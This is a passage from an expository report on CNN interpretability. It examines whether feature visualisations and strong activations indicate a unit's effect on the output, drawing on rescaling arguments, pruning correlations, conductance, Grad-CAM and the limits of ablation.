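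With a strong prior, it is hard to tell whether a detail in the picture comes from the unit or from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer some evidence that the generator alone doesn't determine how the pictures look. They trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels swapped, then visualised its units with the generator. The pictures had the swapped colours, although the generator had learned to imitate ordinary photographs. This shows that the pictures can reflect a global property of the classifier, but the shape of an ear or the background behind an animal could still come from the generator.

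Earlier priors often produce several fragments of a bell pepper scattered over the image instead of one whole pepper. The network may have learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin. Or it may be easier for a search that changes pixels one by one to add another patch of skin than to assemble a pepper. The image alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Olah and colleagues arrange the methods by the strength of their prior. With no prior, the search finds adversarial noise. A very strong prior makes it similar to looking through a dataset, where features that tend to occur together are hard to separate. Their main argument for optimisation is that it can separate what causes a response from what usually accompanies the cause.

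Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make an image-captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and obtained branches and trees without any birds. This suggested that branches alone were enough to produce the caption. They confirmed it by editing the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, after which the network's caption still mentioned a bird. As with the class scores, the search targeted the network's output, so the result does not show that pictures of hidden units are equally informative about what the network will do.

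### Other ways to excite the same unit

Even a good picture shows only one way of exciting a unit. Olah and colleagues concede that optimisation generally yields "just one extremely positive example", whereas a dataset contains images that excite the unit to different degrees.

They describe a unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, whose picture shows eyes and downward-curving edges, suggesting that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had edges curving upwards, but all had the texture of fur. The dataset images broadly fit this pattern, and included a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. In *Diverse feature visualizations*, Cadena (2018) independently developed the same idea, optimising a batch of images to excite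 a unit strongly while differing from one another as much as possible.

Olah and colleagues found that rewarding differences between images can introduce unrelated features, including eyes, and can make the images differ in unnatural ways. For another unit, it revealed cats, foxes and cars, which have no obvious common theme. A varied set can correct a description that is too narrow, but it gives little information about weak or moderate responses because every image still comes from the top of the unit's range. *Exemplary natural images explain CNN activations better than state-of-the-art feature visualization* found that ordinary photographs help people predict a unit's responses better than optimised images do.

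### Random directions

Well before most of these refinements, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), including Erhan, questioned the more basic assumption that single units deserve special attention. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared reading a layer's activations one unit at a time with taking a weighted sum of all the units. If a layer has two units with activations of 5 and 1, reading the first gives 5, and a sum with weights of 0.6 and −0.8 gives 2.2. Any such list of weights defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and a single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

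Szegedy and colleagues chose directions at random and looked for the images with the highest values along them. They searched images that the network had not been trained on, rather than synthesising new ones. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a rounded stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The top images for random directions in AlexNet also had much in common. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random directions for finding meaningful features.

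Given this result, if a unit's nine strongest images all show the same kind of thing, that is only weak evidence that the network has dedicated the unit to detecting it, since the strongest images for an arbitrary mixture of units also look alike. One possible reason is that a trained network gives similar images similar activations in its upper layers, so the images furthest along almost any direction will tend to resemble one another.

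However, Szegedy and colleagues only showed example images and did not measure how often single units or random directions produced a coherent set. Olah and colleagues later found that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units, and cited similar results from other researchers. Single units are therefore probably somewhat special, but a coherent set of top images is weaker evidence of this than it appears.

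Szegedy and colleagues also noted that the images producing the strongest activations show a layer's behaviour on only a particular subset of inputs. This limitation applies to both single units and random directions.

### The grey square

The other warning comes from Huszár (2017), who argued in *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles* that in a space with many dimensions, the peak of a function may look nothing like the inputs that normally give it high values. Olah and colleagues had shown optimised pictures beside dataset images that excite the same units, and sometimes the two looked very different. By Huszár's argument, this difference does not establish that the optimised picture reveals what the unit really detects.

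His example is a unit that responds perfectly to images of random noise. Suppose each pixel's difference from mid-grey is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable difference for every pixel is zero, so the most probable image is a plain grey square. If the unit's activation rises with the probability of an image under this distribution, the grey square activates it most. Someone who saw only that square would not guess that the unit detects noise.

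The mathematics is short. Up to a constant, the logarithm of an image's probability density is

log p(x) = −½‖x‖²

which is largest when x is zero. But an image with 10,000 pixels drawn from this distribution almost always has a norm close to 100, so its log-density is about 5,000 below the peak. Each noisy image is far less probable than the grey square, but there are so many more of them that in practice every sample is noisy. If the unit's activation were equal to log p(x), its strongest response would be to an image that it would practically never receive from the distribution it detects.

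The type of constraint also matters. A penalty on the norm, like the one Simonyan and colleagues used, would favour the grey square even more. With the norm fixed at 100, as in the method of Erhan and colleagues, every allowed image would give this unit the same activation, whether it showed noise, stripes or a dog. The search would therefore stay wherever it started.

Huszár offers this as a possibility and doesn't claim that anyone has found such a unit. A real unit needn't compute anything like a probability. For example, a unit that measured how much neighbouring pixels differ would respond most to an image with extreme contrast, not a blank one. Huszár concludes only that the pictures have limited diagnostic value, and that a mismatch between an optimised image and the dataset images doesn't show that the dataset images were misleading.

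Sampling avoids the problem by drawing images in proportion to their probability instead of looking for the peak. Erhan and colleagues did this by fixing a unit in the "on" state and letting the network generate digits. Nguyen and colleagues describe a later method that is closer to sampling because it adds a little random noise at every step of the search, which keeps the search from settling on one image. A correctly tuned sampler for Huszár's unit would return noisy images and almost never a grey square.

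## Do these methods presuppose that strong activations are important?

The computations in these methods do not depend on strong activations being important. They would all run just as well on a network whose strongest activations had no effect on the output. Researchers make assumptions about strength when they choose which activations to show, and these are mostly assumptions about how representative strong activations are. The idea that a strong activation also has a large effect on the output tends to come from people interpreting the pictures.

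### Computing, choosing and interpreting

Displaying a feature map requires only its activations, whatever their size. A deconvnet needs one activation to start from, which can be weak. Zheng and colleagues projected the weakest activations in a layer as easily as the strongest.

Activation maximisation aims for a strong response, but it compares one unit's responses to different inputs, not the responses of different units. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) describes the search as working from the difference between the actual activation and a desired one, so a researcher could set a moderate target instead. Erhan and colleagues aimed for the maximum because they expected the input that produces it to represent what the unit does.

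Researchers who show a feature map's nine strongest activations similarly expect them to represent the map's other responses. Picking the strongest map in a layer is riskier because it compares different maps. Zeiler and Fergus did this in their occlusion test, where the strongest map often wasn't the most important for the classification. But they only needed a map whose projection they could check, so a weaker one would also have worked.

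| Method | What the computation uses | What the choice of what to show assumes | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature maps | All activations in a layer | Nothing about strength, unless someone singles out the brightest maps | Brighter maps affect the output more |
| Deconvolution | One activation of any size, and the weights below it | A map's nine strongest activations represent the rest | The classification depends on the highlighted structure |
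| Activation maximisation, hidden unit | The unit's activation as a function of the input | The peak represents the unit's behaviour | The network's decisions depend on this pattern |
| Activation maximisation, class score | The class score as a function of the input | The peak represents what raises the score | This pattern favours the class |

Only the last of these inferences follows fairly directly from the computation, since a class score is already part of the output.

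### Disconnecting a unit

If we set all of a hidden unit's outgoing weights to zero, its activation can no longer reach the rest of the network, so its output effect is zero on every input. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022) note in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* that one could remove such a unit without changing the network's function.

Yet every picture of the unit stays the same. Its activations depend only on the weights between the pixels and the unit, so its feature map and its nine strongest images don't change. The deconvnet projection and the gradient that activation maximisation follows use those same weights. If we reversed the signs of the outgoing weights instead, the unit would lower every total it had raised, but the pictures would still be the same. The pictures therefore cannot measure the unit's effect on the output. *How Important Is a Neuron?*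 (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) likewise remarks that optimised images indicate a hidden unit's function but don't identify its importance.

A unit whose outgoing weights are all exactly zero is an artificial case. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues would say that networks containing one have "measure zero", which means that choosing weights at random from a continuous range would practically never produce such a network. But the argument also holds for nonzero weights. Dividing the outgoing weights by a thousand makes the unit's contribution to the next layer a thousand times smaller, and again the pictures don't change.

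### Rescaling a unit

The earlier example with units A, B and C showed that one can increase an activation tenfold without changing the output. This works for any hidden unit in a plain ReLU network. Let z be the unit's total before the ReLU, v one of its outgoing weights, and c any positive number. Multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by c multiplies z by c, and therefore the activation too. Dividing v by c then gives

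(v/c) · max(0, cz) = v · max(0, z)

so the next layer receives exactly what it received before. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) contains a proof of this for every unit in a fully connected ReLU network.

The unit from the beginning of this report has incoming weights 1 and −0.5 and a bias of 1. Suppose it feeds two units in the next layer, with outgoing weights 2 and −1, and let c be 4.

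| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | 1 and −0.5 | 4 and −2 |
| Bias | 1 | 4 |
| Activation on inputs 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Activation on inputs 2 and 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Outgoing weights | 2 and −1 | 0.5 and −0.25 |
| Contributions to the next layer on inputs 2 and 3 | 3 and −1.5 | 3 and −1.5 |

Another unit with an activation of 3 on the same input is twice as active as this unit in the original network and half as active in the rescaled one. Each hidden unit can have its own c, so we can put the units that are active on an image in any order of strength. Gradient × activation doesn't change, because the activation is four times as large and the output is a quarter as sensitive to it.

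The same applies to a whole convolutional channel if we multiply its filter and bias by c. Max-pooling doesn't prevent this, since the largest value in a region is still the largest after multiplication. According to *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021), rescaling also works with the leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative totals instead of replacing them with zero.

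Rescaling multiplies all of a unit's activations by the same number, so the nine images that activate it most strongly stay the same, in the same order. This argument therefore doesn't apply to comparisons within a unit.

Rescaling can change an optimised picture, however, if the search includes a penalty for unnatural images. In the earlier example, the striped row of pixels had an activation of 12 and the smooth row 9, and with the heavier penalty the smooth row scored higher, by 7 to 6. Multiplying the activations by 4 without adjusting the penalty gives the striped row 48 − 6 = 42 and the smooth row 36 − 2 = 34, so the striped row now scores higher. The search gives a different preferred stimulus for the same unit, even though the original and rescaled networks compute the same function.

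Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested how rescaling units affects a pruning method, which makes a network smaller by keeping only the units whose activations vary most across inputs. In an image classifier with 256 units in its second-to-last layer, Asiaee selected the half with the highest variance, rescaled every unit by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, and selected again. The overlap between the two selections (the number of units in both, divided by the number in either) was 0.35, close to the overlap of about a third expected from two random halves. When Asiaee multiplied each unit's variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights, the two selections were identical.

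### Where the rescaling argument stops

Some networks contain steps that prevent exact rescaling. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (Hadji and Wildes, 2018) describes several kinds of normalisation, which bring activations to a similar scale. Divisive normalisation divides each activation by a total that includes other units' activations. In a simplified version, activations of 8 and 1 become 8/9 and 1/9. Raising the first activation to 80 turns them into 80/81 and 1/81. The second unit's normalised activation is then nine times smaller, and dividing the first unit's outgoing weights by ten doesn't restore it. Some layers of Zeiler and Fergus's network normalised across feature maps in roughly this way, so the argument doesn't apply exactly to those layers.

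Batch normalisation is less of an obstacle. It subtracts a unit's average over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels any change in the scale of the incoming weights. The network then multiplies the result by a learned number and adds another. If a ReLU follows, we can multiply both learned numbers by c and divide the outgoing weights by c, and the activation grows as before. The same adjustment works for layer normalisation, which averages across the units of a layer instead of across a batch.

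Exact rescaling isn't possible for every type of unit. Deep belief networks, which Erhan and colleagues studied, traditionally use the sigmoid function, whose output cannot exceed 1, so multiplying its input by 4 doesn't multiply its output by 4. The argument from outgoing weights still applies, because it doesn't depend on the nonlinearity.

More generally, rescaling shows which networks are possible, but not which ones training produces. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) examines how rescaling affects learning. When c is 4, the gradient is a quarter as large for the incoming weights and four times as large for the outgoing weights. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore diverge with further training, and a unit's final scale depends on its starting weights and how it learned.

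Researchers sometimes adjust these scales directly. Zeiler and Fergus noticed during training that a few first-layer filters dominated the others, so they scaled down any filter whose weights had a root-mean-square value above 0.1 to that limit. This makes the brightness of different maps somewhat easier to compare, but the next layer can still give larger weights to the fainter maps.

Asiaee's results on networks without artificial rescaling suggest that the problem may be smaller in practice than in theory. In a 56-layer classifier for 100 kinds of object, Asiaee kept half of the 64 channels that feed the class scores, without retraining. Accuracy was 53.4% when the score used to choose channels included outgoing weights, and only 0.8 percentage points lower, at 52.6%, when it used variance alone. However, this was only one layer of one kind of network, and variance isn't the same as strength,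 since a unit whose activation is always 50 has no variance.

### Reasons to expect strong activations to matter

Defenders of these methods can reasonably reply that a heuristic is enough. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) presents activation maximisation as a heuristic. If each unit extracts a certain feature, inputs with that feature should activate the unit strongly, so it makes sense to look for the feature in inputs that do. This assumes that the strongest responses are representative, which is a weaker assumption than that they have a large effect on the output.

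The ReLU makes this heuristic more plausible because, as Hadji and Wildes explain, it produces sparse activations. If a unit's feature is absent and the unit outputs zero, it contributes nothing to the next layer, however large its outgoing weights are. When the feature is present, a stronger activation contributes more. Max-pooling further supports the heuristic because it passes on only the strongest activation in each region of a channel.

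But a unit can also affect the output by being inactive. If a unit's activation is usually 5 but is 0 on a particular image, the next layer receives less from it than usual, and replacing the 0 with the average could change the classification. The top nine images would not show this effect.

Training gives units a reason to respond to useful things. For a network that learns from labels, let L be the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. When a hidden unit is active, the gradient for its incoming weight wᵢ is

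∂L/∂wᵢ = xᵢ · (v₁δ₁ + v₂δ₂ + … + vₘδₘ)

where xᵢ is the input that the weight multiplies, v₁ to vₘ are the unit's outgoing weights, and δ₁ to δₘ are the sensitivities of the loss to the totals of the units it feeds. If all the outgoing weights are zero, so is the gradient. The labels can therefore shape what a unit detects only to the extent that the unit affects the output.

This seems to me the best argument for treating a clear preferred stimulus as evidence of importance, but it has two weaknesses. A unit may have had an effect early in training and lost most of it later. A unit can also have a coherent set of top images without much training of its own, since Szegedy and colleagues found coherent sets for random mixtures of units.

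Some direct evidence also links the strength of an activation to its effect. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) compares a unit's activation with its "relevance", an estimate of how much the unit contributed to a particular output. For one strongly activating unit, the correlation was 0.547. Squaring this gives about 0.3, so a straight-line relationship with activation would account for roughly 30% of the variation in relevance. The paper proposes choosing example images by relevance instead of activation, so that they show the unit when it contributes to a prediction.

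Even the weaker assumption of representativeness can fail. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes how someone could build a network in which a unit's strongest natural images don't match what the unit usually responds to. They would set a bias that suppresses a planted response up to, say, the 95th percentile of natural inputs, so that it appears only above that level. The top nine images would then all come from the planted response. This shows that the strongest activations can mislead even when the images are real photographs rather than optimised ones, although the sabotage is deliberate and doesn't show that ordinary training produces such units.

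### What surveys mean by "important"

Surveys often describe these methods as revealing "important" features, and the word changes its meaning from one method to the next.

Grün and colleagues divide the methods into three classes. They write that methods that reconstruct an input, including activation maximisation, produce a result that "reveals which features are important to the associated filters". This is input relevance, because the features matter to the filter, and they do not say here whether the filter matters to anything else. They describe deconvolution as showing the features "most relevant to the activation of interest", which is also input relevance. For occlusion, they write of the areas "most important to the classification result". This is an effect on the output, but it is the effect of an image region, not of a unit.

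Each of these descriptions is accurate when read in full, and none implies that a strongly active unit has a large effect on the output. But a reader who remembers only that all three classes show what is "important" may assume they measure the same thing.

Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, a field guide for newcomers, are less careful. They define visualisation methods by effect on the output, as methods that highlight characteristics of an input that "strongly influence the output" of a network. But they also describe the highlighted features as those that "cause a maximum response or stimulation influencing the model's output", which conflates activation strength with influence on the output. They place activation maximisation in this category and say it can "visualize important features in any layer", without specifying what the features are important for.

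By their own definition, it should mean important for the output, which the computation cannot establish for a hidden unit. In their more detailed account, however, they correctly explain that the optimised input represents the features that maximise the chosen unit's activation, and that neither activation maximisation nor deconvolution is well suited to explaining individual predictions. They recommend activation maximisation for checking whether a network has learned concepts that people can interpret.

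Descriptions of activation maximisation in other fields can omit this qualification. *Computational pathology in renal disease* (2022), a review of methods for analysing kidney tissue, describes activation maximisation as a way to find the parts of an input that are "the most important" for assigning an output to it. That would fairly describe occlusion, but activation maximisation usually creates a new input instead of explaining a given one. A pathologist who relied on this description might mistake a picture of a hidden unit's preferred stimulus for the reason for a diagnosis.

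### Three misleading assumptions

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that visualising single neurons can encourage three potentially misleading assumptions:

1. The visualisation is representative of the neuron's behaviour.
2. The neuron is responsible for a clearly delineated part of the task or of the network's behaviour.
3. The neuron's behaviour is representative of the network's behaviour.

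Researchers make the assumption about the visualisation when they show a unit's top nine images or its optimised picture. Leavitt and Morcos use Huszár's grey square to illustrate how this assumption can fail.

The assumption that a neuron is responsible for part of the task is stronger than the assumption that it affects the output. A neuron could have a large effect on hundreds of classes without being responsible for any particular one. It could also share a job with ten similar neurons, so that removing it alone would change almost nothing. A picture of a dog's face encourages people to think of the neuron as "the dog-face detector", which implies that no other neuron does the job.

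Generalising from one neuron to the whole network also requires that the neuron be representative of the others. Even a complete account of one neuron might be a poor guide to the thousands of others, especially if the researcher chose it because its picture was unusually clear.

Leavitt and Morcos claim that visualisation encourages these assumptions, but they don't report an experiment on what readers conclude from such pictures, so the claim is partly a judgement about psychology. They argue that an evocative image can give people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful. The wording in some surveys is consistent with their concern but doesn't prove that the pictures caused the confusion.

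They want researchers to keep using visualisation and intuition, but complain that researchers too rarely use the pictures to form hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They suggest showing where the chosen examples lie in the full distribution of responses, which would at least show how exceptional the top nine are. They also recommend being more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels.

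To show what a better hypothesis looks like, they start with the claim that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function, which is too vague to test. A slightly better version is that if selectivity is important, the network should contain selective neurons. Feature visualisation can confirm this, but finding such neurons doesn't show that the network needs them. A still better version is that ablating selective neurons will reduce accuracy.

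If single neurons that detect curves are necessary for the best accuracy, as the strongest version of the hypothesis holds, then ablating one should reduce accuracy on images of round objects in proportion to how selective the neuron is. If the network instead relies more on patterns spread across many neurons, removing a curve-detecting mixture of neurons should reduce accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

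## Do the most active units affect the output most?

Some of the most thorough measurements come from pruning, because engineers who want to shrink a network need to know which units it can do without. Using activation strength as a guide takes little extra computation, because the network already computes activations when it runs.

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) consider it "reasonable to assume" that a channel with small activations is unimportant for the task, because the ReLU makes activations sparse and so lets channels act as feature detectors. To test this, they took a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and trained it further to recognise 200 species of birds. They then removed each of its 4,224 channels in turn by setting the whole feature map to zero, and recorded how much the loss changed on the training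 images.

Removing many of the channels barely changed the loss, though removing a few changed it a lot, and removing some even lowered it slightly. Molchanov and colleagues ranked the channels by the size of the change and ignored its direction, because pruning in that order preserved accuracy better. But running the training images through the network once for every channel is too slow to repeat after each removal, so they compared this ranking with several that were faster to compute.

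### The Taylor criterion

Their own proposal estimates the effect of removing a unit without removing it. Let h be the unit's activation and C(h) the loss, with everything else held fixed. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the loss as a straight line near the current value of h and extends that line to zero:

C(0) ≈ C(h) − h · ∂C/∂h

The estimated size of the change is therefore

|C(0) − C(h)| ≈ |h · ∂C/∂h|

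which is gradient × activation, with the loss as the output. For example, suppose the loss is 0.5, the activation is 2, and the loss falls by 0.1 for each unit of extra activation. Removing the unit should then raise the loss by about 0.2, to 0.7. If the loss curves between 0 and 2, the estimate will be off. Molchanov and colleagues leave out the correction for curvature, mainly because it is expensive to compute.

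Activation is one of the two factors in this formula, so a stronger activation raises the estimate if the gradient stays the same. Ranking units by activation alone means assuming that the gradient is about equally steep for all of them.

The score for a whole channel is calculated by multiplying activation by gradient at every position, averaging over the positions, taking the absolute value, and then averaging over images. Taking the absolute value before averaging over images matters because the average gradient is close to zero by the end of training, so positive and negative effects would otherwise cancel. A channel that raises the loss by 0.3 on one photograph and lowers it by 0.3 on another scores 0.3 instead of zero.

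### How well each criterion predicts the damage

The table gives the rank correlation between each criterion and the measured effect of removing a channel, comparing channels within the same layer. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Network and images | Size of the filter's weights | Mean activation | Standard deviation of activation | Gradient × activation |
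|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

Mean activation is a moderately good guide to how much a unit affects the output in the four networks trained further on birds or flowers, but it is nearly useless for AlexNet on ImageNet. The AlexNet result is the most relevant to early work on feature visualisation, most of which used AlexNet or a similar network on ImageNet photographs.

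A plausible explanation is that a network retrained on birds still has detectors for wheels, text and furniture, which activate weakly on pictures of birds and can be removed with little harm. On ImageNet itself, most detectors are useful for some class, so the ranking has to distinguish between useful channels. Mean activation may be a good way to find unused units but a poor way to rank the others by importance.

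Another result for VGG-16 on birds fits this explanation. Among the tenth of channels with the lowest gradient × activation, the score followed the activation much more closely than the gradient. This is partly because an activation of zero gives a score of zero whatever the gradient is, but removing such a unit does leave the output unchanged. It is therefore safer to infer that a weakly active unit is unimportant than that a strongly active one is important, at least when ablation means setting the activation to zero.

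The correlation also varies by layer. In the bird network, it ranged from 0.41 in the sixth convolutional layer to 0.77 in the thirteenth and last. In that last layer, mean activation did as well as gradient × activation. When Molchanov and colleagues combined the two criteria into one score, the gain over gradient × activation alone was negligible.

Comparing channels from different layers is harder. Without adjustment, the correlation in the bird network fell to 0.35 for mean activation and 0.14 for gradient × activation. Rescaling the scores to have the same overall size in every layer raised the correlations to 0.64 and 0.73. The low unadjusted correlation for gradient × activation may come partly from averaging over positions. Removing a channel removes its contribution at every position, so its effect depends on the sum over positions. Averaging understates this sum more for early channels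 than for late ones, because early feature maps have far more positions.

The 2016 version of the criterion also did poorly on ResNet-101, a newer and much deeper classifier. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) found that its rank correlation with measured effects across the network's layers was only 0.287. Their revised version reached 0.965. It multiplies all of a channel's activations by an imaginary gate, a number fixed at 1, and calculates how sensitive the loss is to that number. This sensitivity equals activation times gradient, summed over the channel.

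The position of the gate mattered a great deal. In a smaller network, ResNet-18, the correlation for the first convolution in each block was 0.955 with the gate after batch normalisation and 0.275 with the gate before it. The rescaling argument suggests that this is because batch normalisation cancels a small change in a channel's scale but not the removal of the whole channel. A gate placed before it therefore appears to have hardly any effect on the loss, even if removing the channel would have a large one. Gradient × activation usually beats activation alone, but it can fail badly when the gradient is taken from the wrong place.

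### Conductance

Gradients also understate a unit's effect when that effect has levelled off. Suppose the output is either a unit's activation or 1, whichever is smaller. When the activation is 2, the output is 1. A slight change in the activation doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero, and so is gradient × activation. Yet setting the activation to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

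Dhamdhere and colleagues designed a measure called conductance to deal with this problem. It starts from a baseline input x′ that carries no information, such as a black image, and gradually turns it into the real input x. If F is the network's output and y is the activation of a hidden unit, the unit's conductance is

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

where i runs over the pixels and both derivatives are taken at the intermediate image x′ + α(x − x′). As α goes from 0 to 1, the image fades in from black. At each small step, the formula multiplies the change in the unit's activation by the output's sensitivity to that activation, and the integral adds up the products.

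In the example, the activation rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of the fade, while the output's sensitivity to it is 1, so this half contributes 1 to the conductance. The second half adds nothing because the sensitivity is zero. The total conductance is therefore 1, which matches the effect of removing the unit. In any layer, the conductances of all the units add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. Activations and gradient × activation do not have this property.

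Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with these two measures and with internal influence, an earlier measure that averages the output's sensitivity to a unit over the same fade. Internal influence, which is 0.5 in the example, does not account for how much the unit's activation changes. It also depends on the unit's scale. Multiplying the unit's activations by 4 and dividing its outgoing weight by 4 cuts its internal influence to 0.125 but leaves its conductance at 1.

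### Removing filters from GoogLeNet

The main test used GoogLeNet and 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, Dhamdhere and colleagues took the ten of 5,484 filters that a measure ranked highest. They removed these filters one at a time and recorded how much the predicted class's score fell. The table shows the correlation between each measure and this fall. The last two columns come from a separate test of filter selection.

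| Measure | Correlation with the effect of removal | Accuracy with 5 selected filters | Accuracy with 10 selected filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 48.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | 48.5% | 62.2% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 81.6% |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 76.0% |

Among the ten most active filters for a photograph, a filter's activation is almost no help in predicting the size of its effect. However, the test did not compare these ten with the thousands of less active filters, and a relationship that holds across a whole population can disappear among its highest members. Height, for example, predicts success in basketball much less among professionals, who are nearly all tall, than among people in general. The filters also came from several layers, and the results for VGG-16 suggest that differences in scale between layers make raw activation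 a worse predictor.

The other three measures were also restricted to ten filters and did far better, so the restriction doesn't fully explain activation's poor result. Activation did worse partly because a ReLU activation is never negative, so unlike the others, it can't show whether a unit raises or lowers a class's score.

The test favours gradient × activation, which scored 0.92, because removing one filter at a time is close to what a gradient describes, the effect of changing one thing while everything else stays the same. In the earlier example with units A, B and C, gradient × activation matched the effect of removal exactly. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out this bias, which means the test can't show whether gradient × activation is better than conductance. It can still distinguish both from activation, which doesn't benefit from the bias.

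The filter-selection test avoids this bias. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose four sets of five ImageNet classes: one of dog breeds, one of boats and ships, and two random sets. For each measure, they found the filters with the highest scores for any of the five classes and trained a linear classifier using only those filters. With five filters, activation reached 37.8% accuracy on the boats and ships, compared with 32.9% for gradient × activation and 20% for guessing, so the most active filters do carry some information about the class. Averaged over the four sets, however, activation came last. A filter that responds strongly to almost every photograph would rank high by activation but would not help tell classes apart.

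This second test measures how well a filter predicts the class, not how much GoogLeNet relies on it. Removing filters cumulatively gives the best evidence of reliance. Removing filters in order of conductance changed the network's prediction after 3.7 removals on average. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 photographs.

### Weighting feature maps by class

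If activation alone is a poor guide, one remedy is to weight each feature map by its effect on a class before displaying it. Class activation mapping, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced, does this for networks with a particular design. The last convolutional layer's maps each shrink to a single number by summing over positions, and each class score is a weighted sum of those numbers. If fₖ(x, y) is the activation of map k at position (x, y) and wₖ is its weight for the chosen class, the class activation map is

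M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(x, y)

Adding up M over all positions gives the class score exactly, so each value of M is that position's contribution to the score.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a lawn, and one map responds to grass and another to fur. The grass map has an activation of 10 on the lawn, the fur map has an activation of 3 on the dog, and both are 0 elsewhere. Adding the maps makes the lawn look more than three times as important as the dog. If the weights for the class "dog" are 0.1 for grass and 1 for fur, the class activation map is 1 on the lawn and 3 on the dog. If the weights for "lawnmower" are 1 for grass and −0.5 for fur, the same activations give 10 on the lawn and −1.5 on the dog.

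Zhou and colleagues distinguish between a feature map, which shows where a visual pattern is present, and its weight, which shows how important that pattern is for a class. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for the class "dome" highlights the rounded top and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part, although both use the same activations.

They also rank units for each class by weight, and only then show the images that activate the chosen units most. For the Lakeland terrier, this picks out units that detect dog faces and body fur. They use strong activations only to show what a unit detects, and use its weight to decide whether it is worth showing. The ranking isn't perfect, because a unit with a large weight may rarely be active, and rescaling a unit changes its weight as well as its activation. Ranking by weight times typical activation would be safer.

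Most networks don't have the required design. Zhou and colleagues had to replace the final layers of theirs and retrain, which usually cost one or two percentage points of accuracy. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removes this requirement by calculating the weights from gradients. If Aₖ is a feature map with Z positions and s is the class score before the softmax, the weight is the average gradient over the map:

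αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂s/∂Aₖ

The picture is then ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ). In the kind of network Zhou and colleagues used, the weights αₖ equal theirs up to a constant factor.

The final ReLU discards positions that count against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without it, the heatmaps sometimes highlighted more than the intended object. They also tried reversing the sign of the gradients, which highlights the regions that lower the score. A dog in the image may be the main evidence against "cat", and the feature maps that respond to the dog may be among the most active in the layer.

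"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" compares Grad-CAM with the occlusion test on 2,510 photographs, checking whether the regions it highlights are those where a covering patch changes the class score. The rank correlation was 0.254, which is low, though higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation and 0.208 for class activation maps. Averaging the gradients probably causes some of the error, because it gives each feature map a single weight, while a feature may help a class in one part of the image and harm it in another.

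Selvaraju and colleagues ran a more practical check on a network they had trained to distinguish doctors from nurses. Grad-CAM indicated that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The improvement supports the Grad-CAM finding. A display of the most active maps might not have revealed this reliance, because a network can respond strongly to a face without using it to choose between the two jobs.

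### What ablation can miss

All these comparisons use the effect of removing a unit as the standard for judging other measures. This is reasonable, but removal also has weaknesses.

The most serious problem with ablation is redundancy. Suppose two units each have an activation of 1, and the output is their sum or 1, whichever is smaller. Removing either unit leaves the output at 1, so ablating them one at a time makes both look unimportant, but removing both lowers the output to 0. Gradient × activation also gives each unit a score of zero, because a small change in either activation doesn't change the output. Conductance gives each unit 0.5 if both activations grow steadily as the image fades in. This seems fairer, so disagreeing with ablation doesn't always mean that a measure is wrong.

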